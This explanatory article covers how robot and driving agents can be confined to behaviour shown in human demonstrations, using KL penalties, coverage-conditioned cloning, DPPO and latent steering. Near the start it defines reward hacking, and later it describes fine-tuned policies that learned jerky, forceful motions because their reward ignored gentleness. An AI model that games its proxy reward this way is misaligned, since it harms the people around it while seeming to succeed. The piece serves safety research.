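# Restricting a learning agent's exploration to demonstrated behaviour, and what that guarantees about its actions

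## Exploration, demonstrations and what it means to stay within them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most of what an untrained agent could try is useless or harmful. One remedy is to give the agent demonstrations, which are recordings of people, or of controllers that people wrote, doing similar tasks. The agent learns from these which behaviours are usual, then mostly experiments with those. Researchers have applied the idea to robot arms, driving agents and language models. The idea could make agents safer, because an agent that only does the sort of thing people do should avoid the disasters that people avoid. How far that holds depends on how engineers measure closeness to the demonstrations, and most of all on what the agent does in situations that no demonstrator met.

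### A robot that hands over a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and hand it to a person across the table. The arm's *state* at each moment is the position of its joints, the cup and the person's hand. It takes an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper, and a new state follows. The standard formal version is a Markov decision process, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a starting state. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The aim of training is to find a policy that collects a high total reward over an *episode*, which is one attempt from start to finish.

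A simple reward for handing over the cup is 1 if the cup ends up in the person's hand and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't account for spilled tea or bruised knuckles, so it is a *proxy reward*, which only approximates what the designers want. Leike and colleagues include this gap in their test environments by scoring each agent on a second function that the agent never observes. An agent is *reward hacking* when it increases its proxy reward while doing worse at what the designers want.

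To find out what earns reward, the agent has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best on present information. The crudest method is to pick actions uniformly at random. Suppose the arm has six possible movements at each step and a handover takes fifteen correct ones in a row. Random choice produces that sequence about once in 6¹⁵, or 470 billion, attempts. At one attempt per second, that is roughly one success every 15,000 years. The real odds are better because many different sequences would work, but each extra step still multiplies the odds against success. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) report in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that the difficulty of finding any reward grows exponentially with the length of the task and the number of dimensions of the action. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm had to lift a block to a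 point in the air. A comparison method without demonstrations always failed, because random movements almost never grasp a block. With 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, the arm learned the task.

Random exploration is dangerous as well as slow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" among five research problems. It gives the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A common rule called epsilon-greedy takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, and it does nothing to avoid hazards. If the robot acts at random on one step in ten, and one action in twenty is hazardous, the chance of at least one hazardous action within 200 steps is about 63%.

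Engineers often hand-code safeguards against dangerous exploration. For example, they might program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are only a few ways to fail and the engineers know them in advance. For harder settings, Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other things, training a baseline policy on demonstrations and limiting how far exploration could depart from it. Their suggestion is an early statement of the idea examined here.

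### Whose behaviour the recordings contain

A demonstration is a sequence of states and the actions that somebody took in them. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. In its most common form, it picks the policy π that maximises the sum of ln π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs (s, a). Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the same objective is the basis for training language models on text.

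The *demonstration policy* is the behaviour that produced the recordings, and it often combines several people's policies. In each state, it is a mixture that weights each person's policy by their share of the recorded visits to that state. These weights vary by state. For example, skilled people seldom let a cup slip, so most of the data on what to do with a slipping cup may come from clumsy people. Mixtures are also a problem for a clone that predicts one average action, because if half the demonstrators pass to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average path goes through the vase.

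The *trusted policy* is the behaviour of the people or controller trusted to avoid the harm in question, such as an experienced nurse. The *base policy* is the one the learner is kept close to, usually a network trained on whatever recordings were available. If the recordings came from the nurse and ten volunteers, the network differs from the nurse because the volunteers act differently and because the fit is imperfect. Keeping the learner close to the network does not remove either difference.

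Demonstrations can play several roles in training, and these roles constrain the finished agent to very different degrees. When demonstrations serve as a starting point, the agent first learns to imitate them and then improves through reward. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) describes agents that began by cloning human demonstrations, or videos whose actions had been inferred, and methods that ended up better than the imperfect demonstrations they learned from. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) reviews the same practice in language-model agents, where expert examples help when reward is rare. Starting from demonstrations does not by itself limit what the agent explores afterwards. Even in the experiments by Nair and colleagues, which used demonstrations throughout training, the robot arm took a uniformly random action with probability 0.1 at every step.

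Demonstrations can also serve as a pool of behaviours to choose from. They yield an *exploration prior*, a distribution over behaviours that determines what the agent is likely to try. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) proposes that a robot explore only among the motions in an expert dataset. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a less strict prior that keeps every action possible, though an action absent from the data can become very unlikely.

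A *penalty for deviation* keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrated actions during reward training. Nair and colleagues added the cloning loss to their training objective, but switched it off wherever the agent's learned value estimate was higher for its own action than for the demonstrator's. As a result, their method often outperformed the demonstrator. However, the value estimate is based on the proxy reward, so an error in that reward can also switch off the penalty.

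A trusted policy can also serve as a *fallback* that takes over when needed. Amodei and colleagues describe an aircraft that may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out in time. Checking this requires a model of the environment. Last, demonstrations can be a *source of inferred limits*. If everyone keeps a full cup nearly upright even when tilting it would be quicker, a learner can infer a limit on tilt and apply it to movements that nobody demonstrated. The inference may be wrong, perhaps because nobody in the recordings had reason to tilt a cup.

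### KL divergence and its two directions

A penalty needs a number for how far the agent has moved from the base policy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two policies P and Q in the same state it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

with the sum running over all actions and the result in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters a great deal.

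Suppose that people never throw the cup, while the agent throws it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly as people do. The agent takes every human action with 0.9 times its human probability, so KL(human, agent) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, the lowest value possible for an agent that throws this often. KL(agent, human) is infinite, because its term for throwing is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0). KL(human, agent) averages over what people do, so throwing has weight zero and affects the result only by lowering the agent's probabilities for other actions. KL(agent, human) averages over what the agent does, so it is finite only if the agent's *support*, the set of actions it gives nonzero probability, lies inside the human support.

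Both orders of the KL divergence are used in practice. Behaviour cloning in effect minimises KL(human, clone), which penalises a clone only slightly for putting some probability on actions that nobody took. Penalties in reinforcement learning more often use KL(agent, base), which is infinite if the agent might take an action that has zero probability under the base policy. But the base policy is normally a neural network that gives almost every action a small positive probability, and those actions no longer make the penalty infinite. If the network gives throwing a chance of one in a million, the agent above scores about 1.06 nats.

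The total divergence for an episode is the sum of the per-step divergences, averaged over the states that the agent itself visits. A *KL budget* caps this total. If the agent once takes, with certainty, an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrated behaviour, that step adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so a budget of 20 nats for the whole episode allows it.

### Safe, recognisable, predictable

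Behaviour is safe if it does little harm, recognisable if it resembles what people do, and predictable if an observer can forecast it. People who argue for staying near demonstrations often conflate these properties. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) observe that predictable behaviour can still involve harmful contact, and that a robot designed to limit contact forces may still be hard to anticipate. For example, a robot arm that always sweeps through the same arc, even when someone is in the way, is predictable but dangerous. Recognisable behaviour can also be unsafe. The force of a collision depends on the robot's inertia, shape and controller, so a heavy arm that exactly copies a human reach can hit harder than a human arm would.

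The word "predictable" has more than one meaning in this literature. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use it for motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They contrast it with legible motion, which lets an observer quickly infer the goal. If two cups are side by side, people expect the robot to reach straight for one, but at first they can't tell which. A path that bends away from the other cup makes the goal clear sooner but looks odder. In user studies, too much of this exaggeration confused people, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the planner could depart from the expected motion.

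Matching expectations in this way is close to being recognisable. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) calls matching expectations explicability, and uses predictability to mean that an observer who has seen part of a behaviour can say how it will continue. A person beside the robot needs predictability to keep a hand out of the way.

Pagliarani and colleagues fit a distribution p to human demonstrations, treat it as a model of what people expect, and propose scoring a completed movement by its average log-probability per step under p. Averaged over the agent's own behaviour, the log-probability of a whole movement is minus the sum of KL(agent, p) and the agent's entropy, a measure of how much its choices vary. An agent can therefore match people perfectly and still be hard to predict, because people's own movements vary.

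Suppose half of all demonstrators offer the cup with the left hand and half with the right. A two-armed robot that imitates them exactly has zero divergence from them and an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A robot that always uses its right arm has a divergence of 0.69 nats and zero entropy. The two are equally hard to forecast for an observer who knows only how people behave. After watching the right-handed robot for a morning, the observer can forecast it every time, but no amount of watching makes forecasts of the imitator better than chance. Pagliarani and colleagues call such estimates proxies, and want them tested against people's reported surprise and how often people step in.

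### New actions, new states and compounding error

Behaviour falls *outside the demonstrated distribution* when the agent takes a new action in a familiar state, such as throwing the cup across the usual table to the usual person, or a familiar action in a new state, such as extending the arm at the usual speed when a toddler is in the chair. Amodei and colleagues imagine another case of the second kind, in which an office robot meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap.

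A per-step KL penalty rises for the throw but may stay at zero for the toddler. The base policy outputs a distribution over actions in every state, including states it has no data about, and an agent that matches this distribution exactly has a divergence of zero. Both cases show up in the *occupancy measure*, a distribution that records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

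A clone can also reach new states through its own small mistakes, even if the world does not change. If it has a 1% chance of erring at each step, it makes no errors over 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and over 500 steps with probability below 0.01. An error puts it in a state that the demonstrators seldom recorded, because they did not make that error, so it has little or no data on how to recover. This is *compounding error*, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces back to work from 1988. In the classic worst case, a clone with an error rate of ε over H steps has at most about an εH chance of going wrong somewhere, and each failure can lose up to H steps of reward, so the total loss is of order εH².

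Foster and colleagues showed that this picture is too gloomy for some clones. They bound the probability that the clone deviates anywhere in the episode, instead of bounding a per-step rate and multiplying. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, cloning with the logarithmic loss falls short of the demonstrator's total reward by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies, n the number of demonstrations and δ the chance that the bound fails. The episode length H does not appear. With R = 1, 2.4 million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 1,600 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 0.1 whether the episode has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If reward can accrue at every step, R grows with H and the loss is linear in H, still better than quadratic.

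This result assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's and share parameters across time steps. Without shared parameters, the bound regains a factor of H. If the demonstrator's choices vary and reward accrues at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H². This case includes recordings pooled from many people, which together act as a demonstrator whose choices vary.

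The result also relies on a clone being able to reproduce an action exactly, which is realistic for words or chess moves but impossible for joint torques. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even when the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. In the paper's construction, the error grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

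The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system and destabilises the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the learner faces. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert. The bound covers every method that learns from expert data alone, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, looks only at the current state and has a simple form of randomness. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. Cloning works if the expert data are sufficiently spread out, and the construction need not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time.

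Action chunking, or committing to several actions at a time, is now standard in robotics. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Clones that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, and chunked clones in 89.2%. Clones that chose each action from an observation several steps old did better still, at 94.0%. The researchers attribute this to older states having had less time to accumulate error, which leaves them closer to the demonstrations. In theory, chunks of k actions reduce the worst-case growth over H steps from 2^H to about (k+1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, that is still a factor of 26 billion, so the evidence for chunking comes from the experiments.

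In one of their examples, people opening a drawer paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A clone that sees only the current moment can't tell how long it has paused, so it waits or moves with some probability at each step, leaves the demonstrated path at the handle and ends up in states it has no data for. Chunking fixes this, but the arm takes no new observations while it carries out a chunk. During a handover, if the person draws back their hand halfway through a chunk, the arm keeps moving towards where the hand was.

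## Robots that explore among the behaviours experts have shown

A robot that closely imitates its demonstrators explores poorly because it keeps repeating their most common behaviour. *Behavioral Exploration*, by Andrew Wagenmaker, Zhiyuan Zhou and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of someone asking a robot for a cup when there are several on the table. The robot should pick one up and, if it is the wrong one, try another. It should not swing its arm at random, pick up a plate or keep offering the same cup. The researchers train robots to explore this way from recordings alone, with no reward.

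### Measuring what the robot has already tried

The method needs a number for how much ground the robot has covered. It describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called *features*, such as the coordinates of the gripper or the output of a network that processes camera images. For a history h of visited states, Λ(h) is the sum of the matrices φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, and the coverage is

cov(h) = 1 / tr[ (Λ(h) + λI)⁻¹ ].

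Here tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse finite. If there are finitely many states and each has its own feature, this becomes

cov(h) = 1 / Σ [ 1 / (N(s) + λ) ],

where N(s) counts the visits to state s and the sum runs over all states. The least-visited states dominate the sum. Suppose there are two states, λ is 1, and the robot has visited one of them ten times and the other never. Its coverage is 0.92. An eleventh visit to the familiar state leaves the coverage at 0.92, while a first visit to the other raises it to 1.69.

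A robot that maximised coverage over all states would waste most of its time on useless ones, such as odd arm postures. The researchers therefore define a second version that counts only what the demonstrators covered. They average Λ over the demonstrated episodes, split the result into its principal directions, and keep those with a weight of at least ε. When the states are discrete, this version counts only states that the demonstration policy visits with frequency at least ε.

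With continuous features, the restriction can allow behaviour that nobody demonstrated, because it permits any combination of the demonstrated directions in feature space. Suppose the features are the height of the cup and the speed of the hand. Some demonstrators hold the cup high and keep still, and others hold it low and move fast. These two directions span every combination of height and speed, so the restriction allows the agent to hold the cup high while moving fast, although no demonstrator did.

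### Training on the coverage that followed

Training is behaviour cloning with two extra inputs. The procedure picks a recorded moment, with its state s and the expert's action a. It then draws other recorded trajectories at random and treats their states as a history h, as if the robot had just been there. Next, it computes the coverage of h combined with τ, the states that the expert went on to visit. Finally, it trains the network to predict the expert's action from the state, the history and this coverage number, by maximising the sum of

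ln π(a | s, h, cov(h ∪ τ))

over the recorded moments. The network learns which actions experts took when they were about to enter new ground, relative to h, and which they took when they were about to go over old ground.

Once the robot is running, h contains the states it has actually visited, and an operator chooses the coverage number. A high number makes the robot favour actions that led to new areas in the recordings, and a low one keeps it close to what it has already done. In a simulated maze, the robot visited more regions when this number was higher, so an operator can use it to control how much the robot explores. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the robot's behaviour changes because h changes.

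Bayes' rule shows why this exploration stays among demonstrated actions. If c is the coverage number, then

P(a | s, h, c) = P(a | s) · P(c | s, a, h) / P(c | s, h).

The factor P(a | s) is the demonstration policy. If no demonstrator would take an action in state s, this factor is zero, and so is the product. Conditioning on coverage therefore changes how often the robot takes each demonstrated action but adds no new actions. This holds exactly for the ideal conditional distribution. A trained network only approximates that distribution, and it has the least data to support its approximation in states unlike any in the recordings, or when the operator asks for more coverage than any recorded example achieved.

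Training uses the plain coverage measure and leaves out the threshold ε. The researchers argue that the threshold is unnecessary because a reweighted demonstration policy stays within the demonstrated space anyway. But without it, no training step screens out behaviours rarer than ε.

### Trying the rare action second

*Behavioral Exploration* includes a small example with two goals. At the starting state, one action leads to goal 1 and another to goal 2. The demonstrators take the second action with a small probability p, which the paper leaves unspecified. If p is 0.02, for example, a clone needs 50 attempts on average to head for goal 2 for the first time, and there is a 13% chance that it never does so in 100 attempts.

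The history-conditioned policy most likely begins with goal 1 too, since both goals are new at that point. On the second attempt, its history contains goal 1, so only goal 2 can give the highest coverage. Bayes' rule then gives the rare action a probability of 0.02 · 1 / (0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · 0), which is 1. The robot therefore reaches both goals in two attempts.

If an agent always takes an action that the demonstrators chose 2% of the time, KL(agent, human) for that choice is ln 50, or 3.9 nats, which is a large departure. The method limits the agent to actions the demonstrators took, regardless of how often they took them. It therefore gives a different kind of assurance from a KL penalty, which would discourage the agent from switching to such a rare action.

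The paper's Proposition 4.2 generalises the example. It says that a policy which always conditions on the highest achievable coverage is an optimal way to cover the demonstrated features, under these assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, the set of actions is finite, and every episode starts in the same state.
- Only the final state of an episode affects coverage, and each final state belongs to one of a finite number of categories.
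- The threshold ε is lower than the probability of the rarest final state that the demonstrators reach.
- The number of episodes equals the number of categories that the demonstrators reach.

The robot then reaches a new category in every episode, and by the end it has reached each category exactly once. The proof also shows that the robot takes only actions in the demonstrators' support, so it never enters a state that they would never enter.

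Physical robots do not meet these conditions. The same arm movement may occasionally drop the cup, and a finite set of recordings may contain no dropped cups. Small errors also compound, as they do for any cloned policy. The proposition describes the behaviour the method aims for, but does not establish how closely a trained network matches it.

The assumption about ε matters when some demonstrators are less careful than others. The paper allows the demonstration policy to be a mixture of several people's behaviour, and requires only that this behaviour be a reasonable guide to what might be useful. The following example is inferred from the design and was not tested in the experiments. Suppose 100 people each hand over a cup once: 98 carry it across, one slides it along the table and one tosses it. A clone tosses the cup about once in 100 attempts. If the features distinguish the three methods,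 the history-conditioned robot tries each method once in its first three attempts, so one of them is a toss.

The method thus steers the robot towards rare behaviours, whether they come from unusual skill or from carelessness. Exploration corrects for an action's rarity, but that rarity is also evidence about safety, because 98 people out of 100 may have had a reason not to toss or slide a cup. Raising ε would remove the toss, but also the one recording in which somebody caught a slipping cup. Choosing the demonstrators carefully avoids this trade-off but leaves fewer recordings to learn from.

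One of the paper's tests, in a two-dimensional maze, gives a harmless example of the tendency towards rare behaviour. The clone mostly visited the centre, where the demonstrations were densest. The history-conditioned policy went to places that the demonstrations rarely reached, including the lower left corner. When it was given a history from the right side of the maze, it concentrated on the left.

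### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings and on a real robot arm. In Antmaze, a four-legged robot had to find goals at unknown places in a maze. Each method had 20,000 steps, and the episodes were shortened so that wandering would not be enough to find the goals. In Kitchen, an arm had 3,000 steps to complete each of several tasks at least once. The training data for both came from existing suboptimal datasets, with the rewards removed.

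The Libero benchmark has 90 manipulation tasks in 21 scenes, with 50 successful human demonstrations of each task. In the main test, the researchers picked one of the two to seven tasks in a scene and did not tell the robot which one. The robot had 15 attempts to complete it.

| Method | Antmaze goals reached | Kitchen tasks completed | Hidden Libero tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-conditioned policy | 55.6% | 92.2% | 82.4% |
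| Behaviour cloning | 28.5% | 30.6% | 59.0% |
| SUPE (learns skills from data, then trains online with a novelty bonus) | 19.5% | 95.6% | 26.7% |
| RND (novelty bonus, no demonstrations) | 0% | 8.1% | not tested |

On Libero, the history-conditioned policy needed between a third and a half as many attempts as cloning. Adding random noise to the clone's actions, which varies them without restricting them to demonstrated behaviour, raised its success on hidden tasks from 59.0% to 68.4%. But the noise also made the clone less competent. When the researchers told the robot which task to do and allowed six attempts, noise lowered the clone's success from 97.7% to 95.0%, while the history-conditioned policy solved 99.3%.

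The results in Antmaze were similar. The robot's legs can take a vast number of postures, but the demonstrations contain only ordinary walking. The history-conditioned policy kept walking normally and reached about 24 regions of the maze on average. Methods that used online reward training to find novelty, without learned skills, reached fewer than four.

For the test on a real WidowX arm, the researchers trained the policy on more than 60,000 recordings of people operating a robot remotely. The arm had five attempts to touch both of the objects in front of it. The method succeeded roughly 40% more often than both cloning and OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot model about 100 times larger, and it needed two fewer attempts on average. OpenVLA tended to repeat the same choice. When told to pick up "the silver pot" with two present, it went for the right-hand pot in seven of eight trials. When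 told to pick up "the other silver pot", it reached left twice and right four times, and touched neither pot in the other two trials. These numbers are rough because there were only eight trials per task.

All of these experiments measured success and coverage, but none measured harm. On the WidowX arm, any contact between the gripper and an object counted as reaching it, so a trial in which the arm knocked over both pots would have passed. The coverage measure also missed most of what could go wrong, because its features came only from the arm's readings of its own position on Libero and only from the gripper's position on the WidowX. It could not distinguish carrying a full cup from carrying an empty one along the same path.

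The researchers name one limit themselves. Some tasks may require exploration beyond the demonstrated behaviours, and they leave open how demonstrations could help there.

### Improving a cloned policy with reward

Training with reward is the usual way to get beyond the demonstrations. Many robots now use a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random numbers into an action, or a chunk of actions, over a series of denoising steps. During cloning, engineers add noise to recorded actions and train the network to predict that noise, so that the network can later remove it. The history-conditioned policy above was a diffusion policy.

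*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPPO, a method for improving such a policy with reward. At each denoising step, the policy computes a slightly cleaner action and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise. DPPO treats each step as a separate decision. Because the probability of a Gaussian step has a simple formula, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can make the steps that led to reward more likely.

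The noise at every step also affects what the robot tries. As a simplification, suppose the demonstrated actions form a continuous range. Each denoising step halves the action's distance from that range and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Later steps shrink the earlier noise, so after ten steps the spread away from the range is about 0.115, barely more than one step's noise would produce. Noise along the range isn't corrected, so it accumulates to a spread of about 0.32 over the same ten steps. The robot's trials therefore vary much more in the ways the demonstrators varied than in other ways. A policy that computes a finished action and then adds noise has no later step to correct a bad sample.

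Ren and colleagues checked this on a task called Avoid, in which a robot arm must cross a table without hitting obstacles. They used three sets of demonstrations, each containing two distinct routes, and rewarded the robot only for arriving by the topmost route. In the first round of reward training, DPPO's trials spread widely around the demonstrated routes. A policy that added Gaussian noise to its final action produced less structured trials, and one that used a mixture of Gaussians covered a smaller area.

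In one experiment, the researchers varied only the minimum noise per denoising step, from 0.001 to 0.2. More noise widened the spread of trials on Avoid, but the trials stayed near the two demonstrated routes. On a simulated manipulation task called Can, the noise level made no difference to success. On a harder one called Square, the policy collapsed during training unless the minimum was at least 0.1. The researchers conjecture that with less noise it over-optimised on a narrow set of experiences. Overall, they found that an intermediate range worked best, with too little exploration below it and too much noise in the actions above it.

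These pictures of trials near the data come from the start of reward training, and nothing in DPPO keeps the policy near the data afterwards. The denoising network draws the policy towards demonstrated actions, but reward training changes that network, and Ren and colleagues add no penalty for departing from the cloned policy. PPO does restrain each update, but it compares the new policy with the previous one, so the reference point moves with the policy. If each update raised the probability of some denoising step by 10%, a hundred updates in the same direction would multiply that probability by almost 14,000.

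Ren and colleagues left out the penalty because they found that exploration near the data kept the robot's behaviour natural without one. Their best evidence is a task in which a robot arm fits a furniture leg into a hole, where this kind of exploration improved real-world success more than a penalty did. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm, where DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 trials (80%). The policy with Gaussian noise reached 88% in simulation, but on the real arm its movements were jittery and it failed every trial. Adding a cloning penalty to the Gaussian policy raised its real success to 50% but cut its simulated success to 53%.

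A later application of DPPO had less natural results. *REFINE-DP* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it on a humanoid robot that opens doors and carries boxes. A diffusion policy plans the movements of the body and hands, and a separate controller moves the joints to follow the plan. When the researchers fine-tuned only the planner, it learned to issue excessive commands, which led to large forces and to jerky motion when contact changed unexpectedly. A reward for moving the box doesn't measure how gently the robot moves it. Training the controller along with the planner halved some of the tracking errors and reduced hand speed by about 15%. To make the real robot more stable and accurate in tests, Gu and colleagues also capped its walking speed at 0.2 metres per second and its hand speed at 0.05 metres per second, limits that apply whatever the policy has learned.

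Departing from the demonstrations also had benefits. The researchers started the humanoid from distances, angles and headings well outside those in the demonstrations. From the most extreme of these, the cloned policy never succeeded, while the fine-tuned one succeeded more than 80% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the cloned policy often got stuck after an error, while the fine-tuned one would take a few small steps towards a door handle it had missed and try again. A rule that held the robot strictly to its original behaviour would have prevented both the excessive forces and these recoveries.

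Luo, Sun and Song (2026) point out in *DF-ExpEnse* that reward training can also narrow a policy to fewer and fewer of the demonstrated ways of doing a task, which leaves less to explore. Their method draws several candidate actions at each step and picks the one with the best combination of estimated value and uncertainty. To maintain variety, it can draw some of the candidates from the original cloned policy. This keeps the old behaviours available but does not exclude new ones, because the other candidates still come from the fine-tuned policy and the choice still depends on estimated value.

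### Freezing the policy and choosing its noise

A stricter approach leaves the cloned network unchanged. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion policies that add no noise after the start, so the initial random numbers, w, fully determine the action in a given state. Normally w is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. In the paper's method, DSRL, a small second policy instead learns from reward which w to feed in. If one value of w makes the robot reach to the left of an obstacle and another makes it reach to the right, the second policy learns to supply the one that works.

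The idea grew out of earlier work on *skill priors*, in which an agent learns a compact code for behaviour from demonstrations and then explores in that code. Parrot, by Singh and colleagues, also chose the input noise of a frozen network, but that network was invertible, so every action remained possible. With a diffusion policy, there may be no input that produces a given action. SPiRL, which Pertsch, Lee and Lim presented in 2021, learned short sequences of actions as skills, together with a prior over which skill to use in each state. R2D3, a DeepMind agent from 2019, replayed demonstrations alongside its own experience during training but did not confine its exploration to them.

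DSRL learns quickly when the cloned policy already contains a solution. A policy cloned from 10 demonstrations put a cube in a bowl with a real robot arm in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 episodes of steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10. Steering also raised the success of π₀, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, at turning on a toaster from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20.

They also varied the demonstrators' skill, using recordings from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. The cloned policies differed greatly in quality. With steering, only the policy cloned from inexperienced operators started out behind, and it soon caught up. Steering by reward can therefore draw good behaviour out of poor demonstrations, as long as the reward measures what matters. Here the reward measured only success at the task, so if an inexperienced operator bangs the gripper on the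 table and still completes the task, the reward does not discourage the banging.

Wagenmaker and colleagues write that, by construction, any noise input w leads to an action within the demonstrated distribution. They say this is why DSRL can learn from a fixed dataset without an extra penalty for unfamiliar actions. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) goes further and calls the support of the dataset the "safe manifold". This does not amount to a safety guarantee, because demonstrated actions can be harmful. Also, as Wagenmaker and colleagues observe elsewhere in their paper, the network learned to produce demonstrated actions only from noise that resembles Gaussian noise.

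That second problem gets worse as policies grow. The more numbers a Gaussian noise vector contains, the less its length varies in relative terms. *LoRN* (2026) calculates that the length varies by about 13% for a small diffusion policy with 28 noise values and by 0.1% for a large one with 506,880. The large policy was in effect trained on noise of only one length. A steering policy that picks a much longer vector gives it an input unlike any in its training, even though the robot may be in an ordinary state.

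Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, observed this in a simulated running task, where DSRL's performance fell as its noise vectors grew longer. Their alternative draws ordinary Gaussian noise and adds a learned shift Δ, whose average squared length must stay below a limit δ. They show that the KL divergence between shifted and ordinary noise is approximately half that average, so their usual δ of 0.35 limits the divergence to about 0.175 nats. Passing both kinds of noise through the same fixed network cannot increase the divergence, so about the same limit applies to the divergence between the robot's actions and the cloned policy's.

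This is a much tighter constraint than the one in *Behavioral Exploration*. In a state where the cloned policy takes some action 2% of the time, a limit of 0.175 nats allows the steered policy to take it about 15% of the time, whereas the history-conditioned policy would take it with certainty once the alternatives were familiar. But the limit is an average over states, so the steered policy may depart further from the clone in some states if it departs less in others. Like any limit relative to a clone, it also guarantees little in states where the clone's own behaviour is arbitrary.

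Researchers still disagree about whether freezing the network blocks useful new behaviour. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *X-NavDP* that it does for robots navigating buildings. Their demonstrations came from a planner that knew the whole map, so it never entered a dead end and never showed how to back out of one. In tests across 24 simulated scenes, DSRL reached the goal in 13.65% of episodes, DPPO in 33.98%, a policy trained by imitation alone in 53.50%, and the paper's own method in 80.48%.

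The DSRL figure is weak evidence for their argument. A steering policy that supplied Gaussian noise would reproduce the frozen policy, so a lack of available behaviours cannot by itself explain a result so far below imitation. The problem was probably in learning which noise to choose. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival method, and its citation for DSRL leads to a different paper. Other results for DSRL are mixed. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) reports that DSRL improved robots significantly faster than training a second policy to correct the first one's actions. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that DSRL fails when applied directly to the larger action spaces of general-purpose robot models.

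The steps Yang and colleagues took to make their own method work provide better evidence. For each trial, they blended a path towards the goal with one that the same network produced without a goal, and sometimes flipped the result left to right or front to back, which could turn a smooth forward path into a smooth backward one. Training collapsed without the blending and flips, but with them the robots learned to back out of traps and go around long obstacles, and success in difficult real settings rose from 10% to 65%. In one of Ren and colleagues' furniture tasks, DPPO did slightly worse than the policy with plain Gaussian noise. They conjectured that this task, too, called for more aggressive exploration than the demonstrations encouraged.

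A flipped path is as smooth as the demonstrations but no longer accounts for obstacles. The planner chose its route because the way ahead of the robot was clear, which doesn't show that the space behind it is clear. Yang and colleagues ran this exploration in simulation, where collisions do no damage.

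## Driving and game-playing agents held close to human play

Drivers at a junction act on guesses about what other cars will do next. If they expect a car controlled by a learning agent to move the way human drivers do, then training the agent to stay close to human driving should help them anticipate it and avoid collisions. Researchers have tested versions of this idea with simulated cars and, in games, with real people.

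### Conventions that only copies share

Many driving and game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, in which every other participant is a copy of the agent. The method needs no human data, and the copies improve as the agent does. It produced superhuman programs in chess and Go. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that reaches the equilibrium will not lose on average against any opponent.

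Driving offers no such guarantee, because road users need to coordinate and there are several ways to do it. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each earns a point if they pass safely, which happens if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play from a random start settles on one side, and by symmetry about half of all training runs settle on the left. An agent that learned to keep left has a perfect training score, but in a country where people keep right it drives head-on into oncoming traffic.

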